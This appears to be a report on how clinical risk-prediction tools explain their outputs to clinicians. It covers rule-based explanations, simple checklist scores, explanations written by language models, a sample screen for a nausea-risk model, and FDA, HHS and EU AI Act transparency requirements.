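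1. The developers train the most accurate model they can. This one used 142 facts about each patient to predict who would need emergency or inpatient care for asthma in the following year. About 4% did.
2. Separately, software searches past records for combinations of up to five facts that often preceded such a visit. It keeps a combination as a rule if at least half of the patients who fitted it went on to have one.
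3. The software drops a long rule if a shorter one predicts almost as well.
4. A clinician removes rules containing facts that could not plausibly raise the risk, then writes interventions for the facts that remain.
5. When the model flags a new patient, the software lists every rule that fits the patient, along with the interventions.

One rule covers patients who had at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different drugs in their asthma prescriptions in the past year. The interventions for these patients include adjusting their prescriptions and helping them keep taking the drugs that control asthma. According to *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations*, the expert's part of the work typically takes a few hours.

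Each rule in Luo's method is a factual statement about past patients, not a description of how the model reached its prediction. If the hospital replaced the model, the same patient would still fit the same rules. The objection that explanations of black boxes are only approximations therefore doesn't apply to Luo's method. But clinicians also can't use the rules to detect a fault in the model, such as the one that made asthma look protective against death from pneumonia.

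The facts may also be less reliable than they look. A rule had to cover at least 0.2% of the 11,332 cases in which a patient later had an asthma visit, so it could be based on as few as 23. The software found 559,834 combinations that met its criteria, and with so many, some will have met them by chance.

Of the 436 patients whom the model correctly flagged, 391 (90%) fitted at least one rule. But those patients fitted an average of 974 rules each, mostly rearrangements of about 21 facts. With a later model at the University of Washington, the average was over 5,000. Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, therefore developed a way to choose the top few, perhaps three. Their formula ranks rules higher if they are short, accurate and widely applicable, have an intervention attached, and do not repeat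 facts from rules above them. This should make the list more useful, but a clinician could easily mistake the first rule for the main reason behind the prediction, when it may rank first partly because it has an intervention attached.

Clinicians can't carry out some of the interventions, such as "provide living wage programs in the area" for patients from poor neighbourhoods. Another rule includes the fact that the patient is Hispanic, which has no intervention. Luo and colleagues classed almost all of the rules as actionable, but a rule qualified if just one of its facts had an intervention, even an impractical one.

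A more serious gap concerns patients whom the model flags by mistake. *Error and Timeliness Analysis for Using Machine Learning* reports that, at the University of Washington, the model correctly flagged 153 patients in 2018 and wrongly flagged 1,310. Rules were available for 134 of the correctly flagged patients. Of the wrongly flagged patients, 380 may have deserved attention too, since they had asthma visits at other hospitals or showed other signs of poor health. If the remaining 930 fitted equally convincing rules, the explanations would not help a care manager tell a false alarm from a real one.

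In their protocol, Luo and colleagues planned to test the method with ten physicians and ten nurses. Each would decide which of 40 patients to enrol in a preventive programme, first from the record alone and then with the prediction, rules and interventions. This could show whether the three together improve decisions, but not whether the rules add anything to the prediction.

A tool can also show a rule as a diagram. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* presents the reason for a recommended ventilator setting either as an "if-then" sentence or as a decision tree with the patient's path highlighted. Eight intensive care staff tried the interface, but all four physicians among them had helped design it, so they were not typical first-time users.

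### Scores simple enough to read

A model simple enough for clinicians to read needs no separate explanation. Haas and colleagues recommend such models whenever they are feasible, and cite evidence that some predict about as well as opaque ones. The simplest kind is a checklist that gives one point for each risk factor and classifies the patient as high-risk above a certain total.

Giving every factor one point loses some information. If Utrecht had turned its nausea model into a checklist, a 50-year-old man whose only risk factor is earlier nausea would get one point, and so would a similar man whose only risk factor is an inhaled anaesthetic. The original formula gives the first man a 47% risk and the second 41%. A hospital might accept losing that distinction for a score that anaesthetists can work out in their heads.

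Finding a good checklist is hard because there are so many combinations of factors and cut-offs. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that uses a large language model to narrow the search. The model receives a description of the data but no individual records. It proposes rules, and ordinary software tests each one on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or duplicate another rule. A second language-model agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles the rest into a checklist. Software then sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

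One of the resulting checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It gives a point for each of the following:

- a fall of at least 15% in a measure of lung function from the patient's best result in five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected value
- lung function at or below 30% of the expected value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

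A patient with two points is at high risk. A clinician can see at once how the score works. For example, anyone with lung function below 30% is at high risk because they get both the second and the third point.

Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average C-statistic of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for decision trees. The gap was larger on some tasks. For patients with acute kidney injury, the checklist scored 0.79 and the decision tree 0.85. The main comparison did not include neural networks or large collections of trees, so choosing a checklist over the most accurate model available could sacrifice more accuracy than these results show. When a language model wrote the checklists without the tests on patient data, the average fell to 0.59.

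Eighteen clinicians compared four of these checklists with scores from an older method that can weight factors differently. When asked which they would rather deploy, they chose the AgentScore version 81% of the time. But the researchers had told them to assume that both predicted equally well, so the result shows a preference for simplicity when it doesn't make predictions worse.

A readable score can still seem opaque, as Q-ADDS did to the nurses in Brisbane. Hospitals that choose a simple model for its transparency have to show staff the points that make up each score.

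### Explanations written by a language model

Clinicians already read notes and referral letters, so written reasons might be more familiar to them than a graph. A language model can predict the risk from a patient's record and write the reasons as it does so, or it can write them from calculations of how much each input contributed to another model's prediction. These two methods can fail in different ways.

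*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes REVEAL, a system that uses the first method to predict type 2 diabetes from doctors' notes. A language model reads the notes ten times and each time gives a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. A smaller model, trained to recognise correct answers, scores each answer for credibility. The final prediction is the majority vote among the highest-scoring answers.

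REVEAL had a C-statistic of 0.58 on records from a US hospital. A small language model trained to answer only yes or no scored 0.65, and a specialised network that traced the order of events in the notes scored 0.72, but neither gave written reasons. REVEAL used models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and today's best language models are much more capable, so the gap in accuracy may not last.

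Even if accuracy improved, a language model could still give a sensible explanation for a prediction that depended on something else, such as the patient's race. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the model that writes REVEAL's explanations by giving it a person's race, ethnicity or sex and no medical information. In some answers it wrote that diabetes was more common among white Americans than other groups, and in others, correctly, that it was more common among Black and Hispanic Americans. Its answers were also inconsistent about whether men or women were at lower risk. Each statement would sound reasonable to a busy reader who saw only that one.

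The credibility scores probably do little to prevent this. The researchers had no explanations that experts had marked as sound or unsound, so they could train the scoring model on whether answers were correct but not on whether the reasons were good. A more direct check would be to remove a stated reason from the notes and run the prediction again. If the explanation cites a high blood sugar result but the prediction stays the same without it, that result probably didn't drive the prediction.

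AICare uses the second method. Its language model receives the risk, the most influential measurements and an instruction to rely only on those figures. Clinicians can compare the text with the ranked list beside it, and some found mistakes. In one case, the text flagged a digestive disease when the patient's record had a zero for it. The chief physician who described this said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Another called the advice "boilerplate", but one obstetrician valued the text as a quick consultation note.

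Zhu and colleagues suggest linking each statement in the text to the data behind it. For a short summary, a hospital could avoid most of the risk by using a fixed sentence with gaps for the names and values of the top factors. The sentence would be duller, but ordinary software could fill the gaps without inventing a disease. Fluency also has a drawback, since written reasons made lay people in the skin cancer experiment more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

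### A sample screen for the nausea patient

The following screen combines features that clinicians have asked for with what the Utrecht team knew about its model. Nobody has tested it.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | **77%** chance of nausea or vomiting after surgery. Hospital average under usual care: 43% |
| Reasons | Earlier nausea (without it, 65%)<br>Abdominal surgery (lower-risk operation, 68%)<br>Female (male, 70%)<br>Inhaled anaesthetic (propofol, 71%)<br>Age 40 (age 50, 74%) |
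| Please check | The software estimated "abdominal" from the surgical department. If this is wrong, the risk is about 68% |
| Not included | Expected opioid use, which raises the risk |
| Next step | Give preventive drugs according to the department's protocol. Check for diabetes or a weakened immune system before using dexamethasone |
| Past accuracy | Of patients with a predicted risk of 59–81%, 69% had nausea or vomiting under usual care |

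The reasons appear as percentages because clinicians in Pittsburgh preferred them and clinicians in Germany struggled with SHAP values. For each figure in brackets, the software replaces one of the patient's inputs with that of the 50-year-old reference man and recalculates the risk. The differences do not add up to the full gap between the two patients' risks, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on a percentage depends on the starting percentage. An anaesthetist who wants exact contributions could open the full table.

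In a busy operating theatre, the screen could show only the risk, the top two reasons and the next step until someone clicks for more. The warning about the type of operation should also stay visible, because the anaesthetist can resolve it in seconds and the type of operation changes the risk by nine percentage points.

The anaesthetist can change only one of the five inputs, the anaesthetic. Removing its term lowers the log-odds from 1.23 to 0.88 and the predicted risk from 77% to about 71%. This doesn't prove that propofol would lower the woman's actual risk by that much. The Utrecht team assumed for planning that each preventive treatment cuts the risk by a quarter, which would bring hers down to 58%. A hospital that wants to show the expected effect of switching to propofol should take the figure from trials of propofol and label the drop to 71% as a change in the prediction only.

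## Do regulators require a risk tool to show its basis?

US law does not require a developer to show any of the information on the sample nausea screen, but a developer who shows it may avoid the rules for medical devices. The European Union has passed a law that will require makers of high-risk AI to help users interpret its output. The law will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

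### The four criteria in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps clinicians diagnose and treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, exempted some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains that exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

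1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

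The first two criteria concern the tool's inputs. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but a series of frequent readings counts as a pattern. Partly for this reason, FDA classes software that watches hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as a device. Many early warning systems would therefore fail the first criterion, however clearly they showed the basis for their predictions.

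The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that informs a clinician's judgement without directing it. A list of treatment options, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, while a specific instruction generally does not. A vendor that adopts the directive format, which seemed to work better in Utrecht, is therefore more likely to have to follow the device rules.

### Risk scores in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

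In its previous guidance, from September 2022, FDA said that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease failed the third criterion for exemption. Such software was therefore a device, even if it fully explained its output.

FDA dropped that sentence in January 2026. It still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its first example of this exception is a tool that predicts cardiovascular events, which is an odd fit because a predicted risk does not recommend any option. The table compares this example with other predictions in the guidance.

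| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of strain on the heart | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| The same events in the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| The same future events, using genetic variants whose relevance is not established | Regulated device |
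| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulated device |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate and oxygen readings | Regulated device |
| Sepsis, with an alert to staff | Regulated device |

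Tools that support urgent decisions remain devices, but FDA does not say how many days ahead a prediction must be for the decision to count as non-urgent. The nausea model would be a borderline case. Its inputs are ordinary facts from the patient's record and nausea is seldom dangerous, but the model predicts nausea within 24 hours, and the anaesthetist has to act during the operation.

For less urgent predictions, the 2026 guidance gives vendors a reason to show a score's basis. The cardiovascular tool qualifies for the exception only if it meets the fourth criterion, and a score of "22%" with no supporting information would not meet it. But vendors cannot count on the exception lasting, because FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules, and its guidance is not binding.

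### What FDA recommends showing

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the tool and for which patients
- the required inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, describing the data and the results of clinical studies
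- relevant information about the individual patient, along with anything that might affect the result, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The first three can go in the software or its labelling, but the patient's information belongs with the output. FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the most important information first, with more detail available on request.

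A chart of feature contributions would cover only part of this list. It would not show that an input was missing or that the developers had tested the model on very different patients. But FDA does consider it important to know what drove a result. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot see which inputs it considered, which variables most influenced the recommendation, or whether the validation data were independent of the development data.

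The list also includes much of what clinicians request in interviews, namely the inputs, the main drivers and evidence of validation. It doesn't include a trend, a threshold for concern or a next step. A tool could therefore meet the FDA's recommendations without helping an anaesthetist decide what to do about a risk of 77%.

The fourth criterion helps decide whether a tool is exempt from FDA's device review. A vendor that reveals nothing about its model can still sell it if it meets the requirements for devices. Babic and colleagues pointed out that these requirements do not guarantee a clinical trial.

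### Urgent decisions and over-reliance

FDA treats urgent tools differently because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA considers both errors more likely in urgent situations, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, even if the developer provides everything on the list.

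This means sepsis alerts are regulated whatever their screens show. TREWS, for example, would not be exempt just because it displays a starred list of measurements. That seems sensible, since busy clinicians at Johns Hopkins seldom explored the list. But it also means the exemption gives vendors no reason to explain the alerts hospitals have studied most.

### Certification of US health records

Another set of US rules applies to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for it. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

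HHS (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, developers whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reported that HHS wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. However, the model card described the tool as a whole, so a developer could comply without explaining why a particular patient had a risk of 40%.

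HHS is abolishing the model card. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements remain in the regulations until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept the proposal to abolish the model card.

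ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. It also said that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule were the proper safeguards for algorithms. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

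The claim about clinicians is plausible, since none of the CONCERN users asked about accuracy unprompted. But Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards mainly helped the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. How often doctors open a card is a poor measure of its value to those staff.

For example, a hospital that knew before buying that Epic's test of its first sepsis model had relied on billing codes would have had good reason to run its own test first. After December, hospitals can still ask for such information in their purchase contracts, but smaller ones may find it harder to insist.

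FDA's fourth criterion partly fills the gap, because a vendor that wants the exemption still has to provide similar information. But the model card applied to predictive tools in certified records whether or not they were devices, and developers had to keep it up to date.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, a category that includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including systems that triage emergency patients.

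Three articles are relevant to a risk tool:

- Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for a hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, give information that helps to explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.
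- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires SHAP or any other particular technique. A developer might satisfy Article 13 with a simple model, a list of the main factors behind the result, or good instructions, depending on what the hospital needs in order to interpret the result.

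The right in Article 86 comes closest to the argument from accountability, but it applies only to the uses in Annex III. A patient whose anaesthetist consulted a nausea score would have no claim under it. The woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's hypothetical case might have a claim if she were in the EU, because a triage system helped determine how long she waited.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems were also postponed, and it is unclear how a patient could use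 Article 86 until those rules apply. The general transparency duties that Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* dates to August 2026 are separate and cover things like chatbots and AI-generated content.

Many tools may be exempt from Articles 13 and 14 even after 2028. A developer that lawfully put a model of a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws offer equivalent protection, and it may limit the duties in those areas.

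According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, lawmakers considered but rejected a larger change, which would have moved medical devices to the part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. They may consider it again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify the rules on medical devices, would also amend the relevant list.

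### What the rules assume about clinicians

The FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 are both based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a prediction will use it to form their own judgement. The experiments provide little support for this assumption, since explanations rarely helped clinicians reject wrong predictions.

Those experiments do not settle the question, because most tested feature contributions or marked images. The FDA also recommends describing the validation studies and flagging missing or unexpected data. If a tool flags that it guessed the type of operation, a clinician can check that guess much more easily than a feature contribution of +0.48. Such a warning could work where a chart of contributions does not, but researchers would have to test it with wrong predictions.

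The assumption that time pressure increases over-reliance has better support, including from the study of hurried pathologists. But clinicians with more time may still not review a prediction properly. The cardiovascular tool qualifies for the FDA's exception partly because its users have time to think, but a general practitioner with a full waiting room may not spend that time reading about a validation study.

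FDA's test also depends on what the software is intended to let users do, so a vendor can pass it by supplying documentation, even if nobody reads it. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not recommend this for every tool. The EU requires developers and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July regulation they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. Under Article 14, staff are nevertheless expected to notice when they are relying too much on a system, which is difficult even for people who know about automation bias.
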